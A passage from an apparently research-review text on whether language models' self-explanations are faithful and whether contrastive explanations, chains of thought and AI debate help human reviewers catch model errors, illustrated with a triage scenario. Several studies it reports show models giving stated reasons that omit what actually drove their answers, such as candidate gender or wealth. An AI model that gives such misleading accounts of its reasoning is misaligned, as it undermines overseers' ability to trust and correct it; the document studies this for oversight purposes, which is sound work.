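The missing facts and the irrelevant sentences also differed in how naturally they fitted the text. Among the third of questions where they differed least, the Part A effect was weaker and no longer significant. All six models were small and open, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and four belonged to the Qwen family or were built on it. It is therefore unclear whether the stated reasons of much larger models would do better.

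Anyone who automates such a test should also check how the program reads the answers. An early version of Rastogi's program mistook the option a model had rejected for the one it had chosen in 17 per cent of the responses he could check. With that error, he would have reported six significant results instead of four.

### What an explanation mentions and what changes the answer

Testing one stated reason can't reveal what the model left out, so *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares everything an explanation mentions with everything that affects the answer. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man of 54 and a woman of 26 for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74 per cent of trials, and its explanations cited the candidates' ages, skills and personalities but never their gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing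 else, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, in 70 per cent of trials, and its explanations still didn't mention gender.

Their method works as follows:

1. A second model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or vital signs.
2. For each concept, the second model rewrites the question with that information removed or changed.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
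4. The researchers estimate how far each rewrite shifted the answers, and count how often the explanations cited the concept as an influence.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two sets of numbers. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to cite the concepts that have the least effect.

One of their medical exam questions describes a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice. She is very thin, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model must choose the best long-term treatment from cognitive behavioural therapy, inpatient psychiatric care, antidepressants and appetite stimulants. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three of the concepts came out like this:

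| Information removed | Effect on the answers | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival ("alert and oriented") | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

A doctor reading these explanations would see sensible references to blood pressure and refused treatment, but she could not tell from them that the patient's alertness affected the model's answer more than anything else in the question.

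Across 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. With so few questions, Claude's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59, so the order of the three models is uncertain.

The method can also expose a false reason for rejecting a foil. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed any mention of the men's wealth and changed nothing else, both models often named the man who had asked for help. The question was no less ambiguous, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain why they answered "undetermined" rather than naming him. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the models to avoid such judgements when a question mentions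 social groups.

Even a high score has limits. The method measures effects by KL divergence, as the *Thought Anchors* experiments do, so a contrastive version would need to use the odds of the fact over the foil instead. If two details in a letter carry the same information, removing only one may have no effect even though the model relies on them.

One simpler test inserts a word into the input and, if the output changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, point out that a model could pass every time by repeating its whole input in the explanation. They prefer to measure whether explanations mention the inserted word more often when it changed the output than when it didn't.

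In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-72B read that an older man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and had to say whether it follows that the man is outdoors. It gave a probability of 99.8 per cent to "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle the question. When the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, it gave 94 per cent to the answer that the man is outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and didn't mention the new word.

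Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger ones consistently gave more faithful explanations. In Matton and colleagues' study, however, GPT-3.5 scored higher than two more advanced models. This may be because Matton and colleagues asked questions about social groups, where safety training can lead a model to leave things out of its explanation, while Siegel and colleagues inserted random words, which models aren't trained to avoid mentioning. The small number of questions in Matton and colleagues' study may also explain the difference.

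### Predicting the model's answers from its explanation

An accurate explanation of a model's decision should help people predict its answers to other inputs. If the triage model's explanation for rejecting "urgent" is that the patient had no loss of function, a reader will expect it to label a similar letter "urgent" when the patient can't hold a cup. Researchers call this property of an explanation *counterfactual simulatability*.

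The first results were discouraging. Rastogi reports that when Chen and colleagues had a language model write changed questions and asked people to predict the answers from the original explanations, the predictions had low precision.

But some of those predictions required information that the explanation didn't contain. In one example, a model explained that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The changed question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader would also have to know how much the model thought a dollar bill weighs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and adds that the earlier study did not compare predictions made with and without the explanation.

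They made that comparison for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions about real records, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted the answers for records that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

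score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 70 to 79 per cent correct, for example, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Explanations of moral choices helped least, with an average score of 6 per cent.

This result is more hopeful than the one on self-proposed changes, although two of the researchers worked on both studies. The studies measure different kinds of knowledge. An explanation that older patients are more likely to have heart disease helps a reader predict many of the model's answers, even if the model can't identify the age at which its answer would change. A reviewer might reasonably trust such a model about which features matter but doubt any threshold it gives.

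In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. One question described a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle applied equally to both versions, so it can't have been the whole reason for the first choice.

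Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as models. They took yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and changed them in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and models. The gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict many answers without explanations. But the gain depended heavily on how the researchers changed the questions, so results from studies with different questions are hard to compare.

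An explanation can also pass this test even if the model has no special knowledge of itself, because any sensible account of the question might help. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored only 2 to 4 percentage points higher. For the GPT-5 models, the average score was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. Another model that saw only the question and the answer could therefore provide about nine tenths of the benefit.

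### Training models to explain themselves

If models can't predict their own behaviour because nothing in their training rewards it, the obvious remedy is to reward it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically collects training examples for this. The system searches a model's replies to real users for unexpected behaviour, then has an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.

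In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program and claimed that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and the model made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it about what the program did.

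The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes-or-no questions about such edits, such as "If the inputs had different names, would your answer change?" Both became much better at this, even for kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. After training, they were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had no special training.

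Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint in the prompt had determined its answer rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model did not improve. The new explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong.

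Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models have special access to their own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Mayne and colleagues, however, found an advantage of 2 to 4 points. The results may differ because Karvonen and colleagues tested two small models after training, while Mayne and colleagues compared the written explanations of larger models that had no such training. Any advantage is small, so a hospital that doubts its triage model's account of itself could reasonably ask a stronger model instead.

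Other researchers are trying different training signals. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models on explanations that the researchers constructed to be more faithful than the models' own, to see how far any improvement carries over. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when it mentions a factor that changed its decision and when it leaves out one that didn't. Without the second part of the reward, a model could earn a high reward by listing every factor.

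For now, testing the model's explanation is more dependable than training the model to give a better one, and it is affordable. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' system cost $1 to $2 with a leading model as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. Checking a single stated reason takes only a few extra runs. A triage system could add the missing symptom to one copy of the letter and an irrelevant sentence to another, run the model on both, and show the reviewer the results beside the model's explanation.

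## Whether contrastive explanations help people catch errors

A reviewer can read a true explanation of a model's answer and still accept a wrong label. To find out whether explanations help reviewers catch errors, researchers have to show people outputs that include known mistakes and count how many of the mistakes they reject.

### Two rates instead of an average

The *catch rate* is the share of a model's wrong outputs that reviewers reject. The *false alarm rate* is the share of its correct outputs that they reject. A trial should report both, because anyone can catch every mistake by rejecting everything. (Many studies report overreliance instead, which is 100 per cent minus the catch rate.)

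Average accuracy mixes the two rates and can hide the answer. As Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, point out, if a model is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who accepts every answer without reading anything also scores 90 per cent. Suppose the triage model labels 100 letters and gets 90 right:

| Reviewer | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels rejected | Correct judgements |
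|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% |
| Reads carefully | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 87% |

The careful reviewer has the lower average, but she has found six mislabelled letters in exchange for a second look at nine correctly labelled ones, and most hospitals would accept that. Zhu and colleagues propose a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, however rare the incorrect ones are. With that weighting, the careful reviewer scores 75 per cent and the other scores 50.

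A trial of contrastive explanations needs three comparison groups. One should work without any AI, to show whether the AI makes people worse at the cases it gets wrong. Another should see the model's answer with no explanation, and a third should get the source material, such as the letter itself or the records behind it. If the third group catches as many errors as the people who read explanations, the reviewer's time is better spent on the source.

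Researchers also usually plant more errors than a good model would make, because a realistic sample would contain too few to measure how often people catch them. This may inflate the results, since people who see a mistake in every second case are likely to be more suspicious than a doctor who sees one a week.

### Arguments for one side or for both

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early trial with most of these groups in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were true, and their writers had tried to make them hard to judge. The model was GPT-3.5, so the results are outdated on what models can do, but they are still useful for understanding how readers respond.

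One group of sixteen people saw only the claims. A second group saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw a one-sided explanation, which gave the model's answer on whether the claim was true and the reasons for it. A fourth saw a two-sided explanation, with one paragraph for the claim and one against it. A fifth saw both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

On average, the one-sided explanations looked like a bargain. People who read them were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the Wikipedia passages and 59 per cent for the claim alone, and they needed about one minute per claim where the passages took two and a half. The picture changes when we separate the claims that GPT-3.5 got right from those it got wrong:

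| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 0.87 | 0.43 |

With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the last column also shows the share of the model's errors that people caught. Three of the groups never saw the model's verdict, and for them the column shows accuracy on the same claims. People who read a one-sided explanation caught 35 per cent of the model's errors, which is worse than they would have done with no help.

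Whether the explanations beat the passages on average depends on how often the model is right. Call that share p. The average accuracies are then:

explanations: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

passages: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

The explanations gain 0.08 on each claim the model gets right and lose 0.19 on each one it gets wrong. If p is the share of claims the model gets right, the two averages are equal when 0.08p = 0.19(1 − p), so p = 0.19 / 0.27, or about 70 per cent. GPT-3.5 was right on 78 per cent of the claims, which is not far above 70, so the averages were nearly equal.

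If the rates stayed the same for a model that was right 95 per cent of the time, people would average 84 per cent with explanations and 78 per cent with passages. They would still miss about two thirds of the model's errors. The rates would probably change, though, since a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

The two-sided explanations raised the catch rate from 35 to 56 per cent, but they also raised the false alarm rate from 13 to 27 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant. The two-sided explanations were not significantly better than the passages, which gave a catch rate of 54 per cent and a false alarm rate of 21 per cent. Adding the passages to a one-sided explanation did not help much, perhaps because people who already had an answer read the passages with it in mind.

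Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. With two-sided explanations, 42 per cent of the reasons were that one side was more convincing. Another 27 per cent were that both sides had reached the same answer, which happened because GPT-3.5 sometimes could not argue against the truth even when asked to. When asked to argue against the correct claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it said that astronomers know of 14, which supports the claim. An argument like that gives a reader who notices it a good clue to the right answer, but a stronger model would provide fewer such clues.

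Even GPT-3.5 could sometimes make a good case for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre's 2,326 wins ranked third in history, when they ranked fifth. GPT-3.5's paragraph supporting the claim repeated the error and attributed it to Wikipedia, while its paragraph against the claim gave the correct rank. Both paragraphs were fluent and specific, and some readers chose the wrong one.

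A newer trial, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), found a similar pattern with harder material. High school graduates judged answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem. Each group had 25 people, who earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

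| What people saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 53.1% | 32.3% |

The one-sided explanation made people more willing to accept any answer, which helped when the answer was right. People who saw the two-sided version caught a larger share of the wrong answers than any other group, and raised fewer false alarms than people who saw only the answer. But the 11-point gap in catch rate between the two kinds of explanation could be due to chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and the standard error of the gap is about 7 points.

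People nevertheless rated 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, against 72 per cent of the two-sided ones. A supplier who relied on satisfaction surveys would have picked the display with which people caught the smallest share of errors.

One-sided explanations don't always do harm. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that they had the highest catch rate of the displays it compared on questions from the American law school admission test, though that rate was only 47.5 per cent. These questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can check the reasoning against the text. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people also relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed inconsistencies.

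### A foil that was worse than the mistake

These two-sided explanations gave separate arguments and left readers to find the difference. Buçinca and colleagues tested explanations that stated the difference directly, in an experiment with 628 people.

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its low intensity and that Natalie could do it indoors with a group.

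The researchers predicted the foil with a simple model trained on the choices of people who had worked without help. Two other groups received contrastive explanations. In one, the foil was a random exercise, and in the other, participants chose an exercise first and that became the foil. The remaining groups had one-sided explanations or no AI. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 under their assigned condition, then five more alone.

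| Condition | Correct in the final tasks, without help | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |

People who had seen the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who had seen one-sided explanations. The contrast seems to have taught them what they had misunderstood about the task, such as the difference between exercises for strength and for flexibility. The two groups were about equally accurate while using the AI, at 0.56 and 0.58. The learning benefit was larger for people who scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to consider other views.

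But the contrast did not help people catch more of the AI's errors. They caught 42 per cent with either kind of explanation. There were also seven exercises to choose from, so a person who rejected a wrong suggestion could still pick another wrong one. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the best exercise 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without AI on the same tasks.

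The design of the experiment explains much of this. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. When they wanted it to be wrong, they had it suggest the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose. The predicted foil was then the next most likely wrong choice, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge was even worse than the suggestion. Participants therefore saw a comparison that favored the less bad of two wrong exercises, and they could not have found the right exercise by reading it more carefully.

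The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the foil is correct. A random foil would occasionally have been the right exercise, and fewer people in the random-foil group accepted wrong suggestions, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The result for the group that chose first is more worrying for a triage department, because the foil was each person's own answer, which is usually the one a reviewer wants to ask about. Earlier research had found that people follow fewer wrong suggestions when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but that advantage disappeared here. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the explanations were more persuasive because they gave reasons why each person's own choice was inferior. When the person was right and the AI was wrong, the explanation gave them reasons to abandon the correct answer.

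Participants also disliked it. They felt less competent and less in control than people who saw a predicted foil before deciding.

The gain in learning might eventually help reviewers catch errors, since people who understand a task better should notice more mistakes. Nobody has tested this, and the final tasks came only minutes after the explanations.

### What people prefer and what helps them

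Winikoff also tested his explanations of belief-desire-intention agents on people. His study is useful mainly for distinguishing whether people like an explanation from whether it helps them.

One study analysed answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group got the full list of reasons for each action, another the shorter contrastive list, and a third no explanation. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six situations.

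People preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations, the full one in two, and neither in the other two. In one case where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to flipping it by tossing the pan. It left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, because that applied to both methods. Winikoff suggests that people had never thought of tossing the pancake and wanted to know why the robot flipped it at all.

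The effects on trust were more consistent. People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who read full ones, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. They were also more confident that the system had acted correctly, though only in two of the six situations. People given no explanation had trust scores between those of the other two groups, and did not differ significantly from either. In two situations, people given full explanations were less confident in the system than people given none.

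None of this measures whether people catch errors. The agents in the study were behaving sensibly, so greater trust was appropriate, but an explanation that raises trust in a sensible agent may also raise it in a faulty one. To find out, someone would have to repeat the study with agents whose programs contain mistakes.

Winikoff cites a study of automated driving that comes closer. Omeiza and colleagues found that people given contrastive explanations understood the vehicle no better than people given ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That decision depends on what the car should have done instead, which a contrastive explanation brings up. But people judging accountability already know that something went wrong, while a triage reviewer doesn't know which letters contain the mistakes.

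### Evidence without a recommendation

If people rely too heavily on a system's recommendations, the system could stop making them. Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it *evaluative AI*. The system may rule out unlikely options, but the person decides which of the others to consider and asks for the evidence for and against each. She can also ask for the evidence for one option rather than another. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a version for skin disease that shows several possible diagnoses, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, with the evidence for and against each.

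Our reviewer would see no label. She might open "urgent" and find the morning stiffness listed in its favour and the normal blood tests against it, then open "routine" and see the evidence for and against that. She can't over-rely on a label she isn't shown, but the choice of evidence can still mislead her.

The two main tests of evaluative AI had conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared it with a recommendation plus an explanation, in a task where people sorted houses into three price bands. Evaluative AI improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance, but slightly increased under-reliance.

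*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. Their score was the average squared difference between their estimate and the true answer, which was 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

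| What people saw | Average error score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score were not statistically significant, but the group with evidence on request, the closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average. Participants who received evidence took longer than those who worked alone.

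Part of the reason may be that only 63 per cent of the people who could request the evidence did so for all four individuals. People also seem to have used the evidence in place of their own thinking. When Kornowicz asked how they had decided, people without AI mentioned about three facts on average, and those with evidence on request mentioned 1.6.

The studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. The house-price system showed some evidence without being asked. The income model was only about as accurate as the people using it, so they had little to learn from it. Because Kornowicz reported an average score, the results don't show whether people did better on the individuals the model misjudged. A hospital that tries evaluative AI should at least show the evidence on the screen without requiring users to click a button.

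A less drastic change is to keep the recommendation and add a second opinion from another person or another AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that this could reduce overreliance without increasing under-reliance, but only when people had to ask for the second opinion and the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. The researchers suggest that people asked more often when the AI was wrong, so they tended to see disagreements when these were useful. Because the second adviser usually agreed with the AI, it seldom led people to abandon a correct answer.

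A second opinion has an advantage over a contrastive explanation because it comes from a different source. A model that overlooked an important symptom will probably overlook it again when explaining why it rejected "urgent". *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes using a language model as a devil's advocate to challenge an AI's explanation. Other tools only put the explanation into friendlier words, and the paper observes that studies of such explanations often fail to show that they help people detect errors. Researchers still need to test whether a devil's advocate helps people detect them.

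### Debate between two advocates

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and reply to each other, and then a human judge chooses between the answers. Researchers have studied debate mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It can also serve as a two-sided explanation in which each side has to answer the other's best points.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate between two AIs with advice from a single AI. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The judges gave an answer, spent three rounds questioning either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or a single copy, and then answered again. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half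 the time. In both formats, the AI had relevant scientific sources to cite.

Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate, and went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with the single adviser. The effect of the single adviser depended heavily on whether it was right:

| Single adviser argued for | Right afterwards, if right before | Right afterwards, if wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
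| The wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

Half of the judges who began with the right answer abandoned it when the adviser argued against it. If we combine the rows, weighting each cell by its number of sessions, the judges resisted a wrong adviser 37 per cent of the time and rejected a correct one 16 per cent of the time. These rates are close to the 35 and 13 per cent that Si and colleagues found for one-sided explanations, even though the model and subject differed and the judges could ask questions.

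The judges chose correctly in about 70 per cent of the debates, in which no answer was marked as the system's own. If one side had been defending a triage model's output, the judges would have caught roughly 70 per cent of its errors and raised false alarms on roughly 30 per cent of its correct answers. By the same calculation as before, a single adviser with the earlier rates gives higher average accuracy than debate once the adviser is right more than about 70 per cent of the time, as most useful models are. The case for debate in such a system therefore depends on missed errors doing much more harm than false alarms.

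*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of trials, with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on both sides of the debate. The claims were about scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject.

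Debate raised accuracy significantly, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, though that is still not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single advocate left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after. However, the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by 9 points, which could be due to chance with only 80 to 90 people in each group.

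Combining several people's judgements helped more. When the researchers grouped the judges after the debates and took a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing. Judges who were at least 75 per cent confident afterwards were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges, so a department could send cases to someone else when the judge is less confident.

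Earlier trials also had mixed results. According to the review by Carro and colleagues, short debates did not help when judges had limited access to the text. Debate did beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a source that the judge couldn't see. When they had no such source, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In 2023, two-sided explanations did not beat reading the sources alone, and neither of the two recent trials included a group that did only that.

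The main objection to debate is that a skilled advocate can argue persuasively for a false answer. Its supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, they found a sign that this may not always hold. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it in 26 per cent of discussions, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it in only 18 per cent. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. The results with human judges are more encouraging, but 42 per cent of the people who watched a debate still ended up with the wrong answer.

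### When the alternative is the right answer

How often the foil was correct when the model was wrong may partly explain why these trials seem to disagree. With true-or-false claims, the foil is always correct when the model is wrong, because there is only one other answer. A two-sided explanation or debate therefore has to include the case for the correct answer, and people caught more errors with these than with one-sided explanations. In the exercise experiment, the predicted foil was never correct when the AI was wrong, and contrastive explanations did not help people catch more errors.

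A triage system with several labels would fall somewhere in between. Let q be the share of the model's errors for which the display offers the right answer as the foil. Then:

catch rate = q × (catch rate with the right foil) + (1 − q) × (catch rate with a wrong foil)

As an invented example, suppose reviewers catch 45 per cent of errors when they see only the label, 65 per cent when they also see a runner-up that is right, and 35 per cent when the runner-up is wrong. The contrast then helps only if q, the share of the model's errors in which the runner-up is right, is more than a third. If q is a half, the catch rate rises to 50 per cent, and if q is a fifth, it falls to 41 per cent. A department can measure q before it buys anything by counting how often the runner-up was correct in past mistakes.

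The rheumatology letter shows how the wrong foil can hide an error. If the patient does have early arthritis, comparing "routine" with "urgent" draws attention to the morning stiffness and to how little outweighed it. Comparing "routine" with "refer" would instead draw attention to the swollen joints, which are a good reason to keep the letter in the department. That explanation would be true, but it would make "routine" look sensible.

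Even with the right foil, an explanation isn't enough if it gives only the case for the model's answer. A judge who had the correct answer and heard from a single adviser arguing against it got only one side, as did people in the exercise experiment who had chosen correctly before the AI disagreed. The reviewer should therefore see what counted towards "urgent" as well as what counted against it. For our letter, that means showing the morning stiffness alongside the blood tests and "when convenient". We don't know whether doctors would catch more errors with such a display, because none of these trials showed people what had actually made a language model choose one answer over another.

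Offering a good alternative also has a price when the model is right. At the rates from the fact-checking trial, 1,000 letters with 100 wrong labels would give these results:

| Display | Errors caught | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 35 | 117 |
| Two-sided explanation | 56 | 243 |

Each additional error caught comes with six additional false alarms. That may be acceptable if a false alarm means a colleague rereads the letter, but it may not be if a patient with a minor complaint takes an urgent appointment from someone who needs it.

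A department could reduce the burden by showing the contrast only for letters where the model's lead over the runner-up was small, since errors are more common there. Buçinca and colleagues instead suggest showing contrastive explanations when the AI is confident. Their purpose was to teach people the task, and a confident model's explanations are more likely to be true.

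## How contrastive explanations compare with feature attributions and chains of thought

A department could show its reviewers an ordinary feature attribution or the model's chain of thought instead of a contrastive explanation. Few experiments have compared these displays directly and counted how many errors people caught. The closest are three trials that used counterfactual explanations or arguments for and against an answer, but none of them showed people why the model chose its answer over a stated alternative.

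### Direct comparisons

Palod and colleagues' trial with exam problems also included one group that read DeepSeek R1's full chain of thought and another that read a short summary of it.

| What people saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 49.0% | 34.0% | 15.0 |
| Full chain of thought | 46.0% | 25.0% | 21.0 |
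| Arguments for and against the answer | 53.1% | 32.3% | 20.8 |

The last column, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, measures how well people told wrong answers from right ones. Someone who guessed or accepted everything would score about zero. By this measure, the full chain and the arguments for and against worked equally well. People who read the chain were more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, so they caught fewer errors but raised fewer false alarms.

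Palod and colleagues write that, compared with seeing the answer alone, only seeing the arguments for and against it led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject more wrong ones. In their figures, the summary also improved both, though by less. In groups this small, a 7-point gap in the share of wrong answers rejected could easily be due to chance.

The arguments against an answer were also a poor substitute for a contrastive explanation. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them using only the question and the answer. For one correct answer, π²/4 − 2, it listed mistakes that would have led to other options, such as a sign error that gives π²/4 + 2. The list provides foils but doesn't explain why R1 preferred its own answer.

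Lee and Chew's *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* compared a feature attribution with the same attribution plus counterfactuals. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth and rated the movement, then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The attribution showed the three measurements that mattered most, such as how far the elbow bent. The counterfactuals showed how much these would have to change to alter the AI's rating.

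The AI was wrong in five of every eight cases. When people saw counterfactuals as well as the feature attribution, they rejected 39 more of the 85 wrong ratings, a rise of 46 percentage points, and 10 more of the 51 correct ones, a rise of 20 points. There are reasons to doubt such a large benefit. Only 17 people took part, and because the AI was usually wrong, people who became more suspicious of it would tend to do better. When the AI was wrong, seeing its rating lowered the untrained participants' performance scores by 18 points with the attribution alone and by 14 with the counterfactuals added. That 4-point difference is hard to reconcile with so many extra rejections.

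*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 288 people decided whether to approve eight loan applications. The AI gave wrong advice on three of them. One group saw a feature attribution and another saw a counterfactual explanation. The rest were given other kinds of explanation, the advice alone or no AI. Neither attributions (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) significantly improved accuracy at the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01.

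In a follow-up analysis, people who saw counterfactuals were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice when deciding whether to follow it (p = 0.005), although they found the explanations harder to understand than attributions. Still, averaged over the applications, people who had the AI's advice rejected only 23 per cent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 31 per cent of its correct ones. The AI probably made its mistakes on applications that would have misled people anyway.

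These results slightly favour counterfactuals and two-sided arguments, but the only clear gains come from a very small trial and from an analysis the researchers added afterwards.

### Why attributions seldom expose a mistake

Researchers have tested feature attributions on people far more often than contrastive explanations, and before 2025 the results were mixed at best. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI that came with explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

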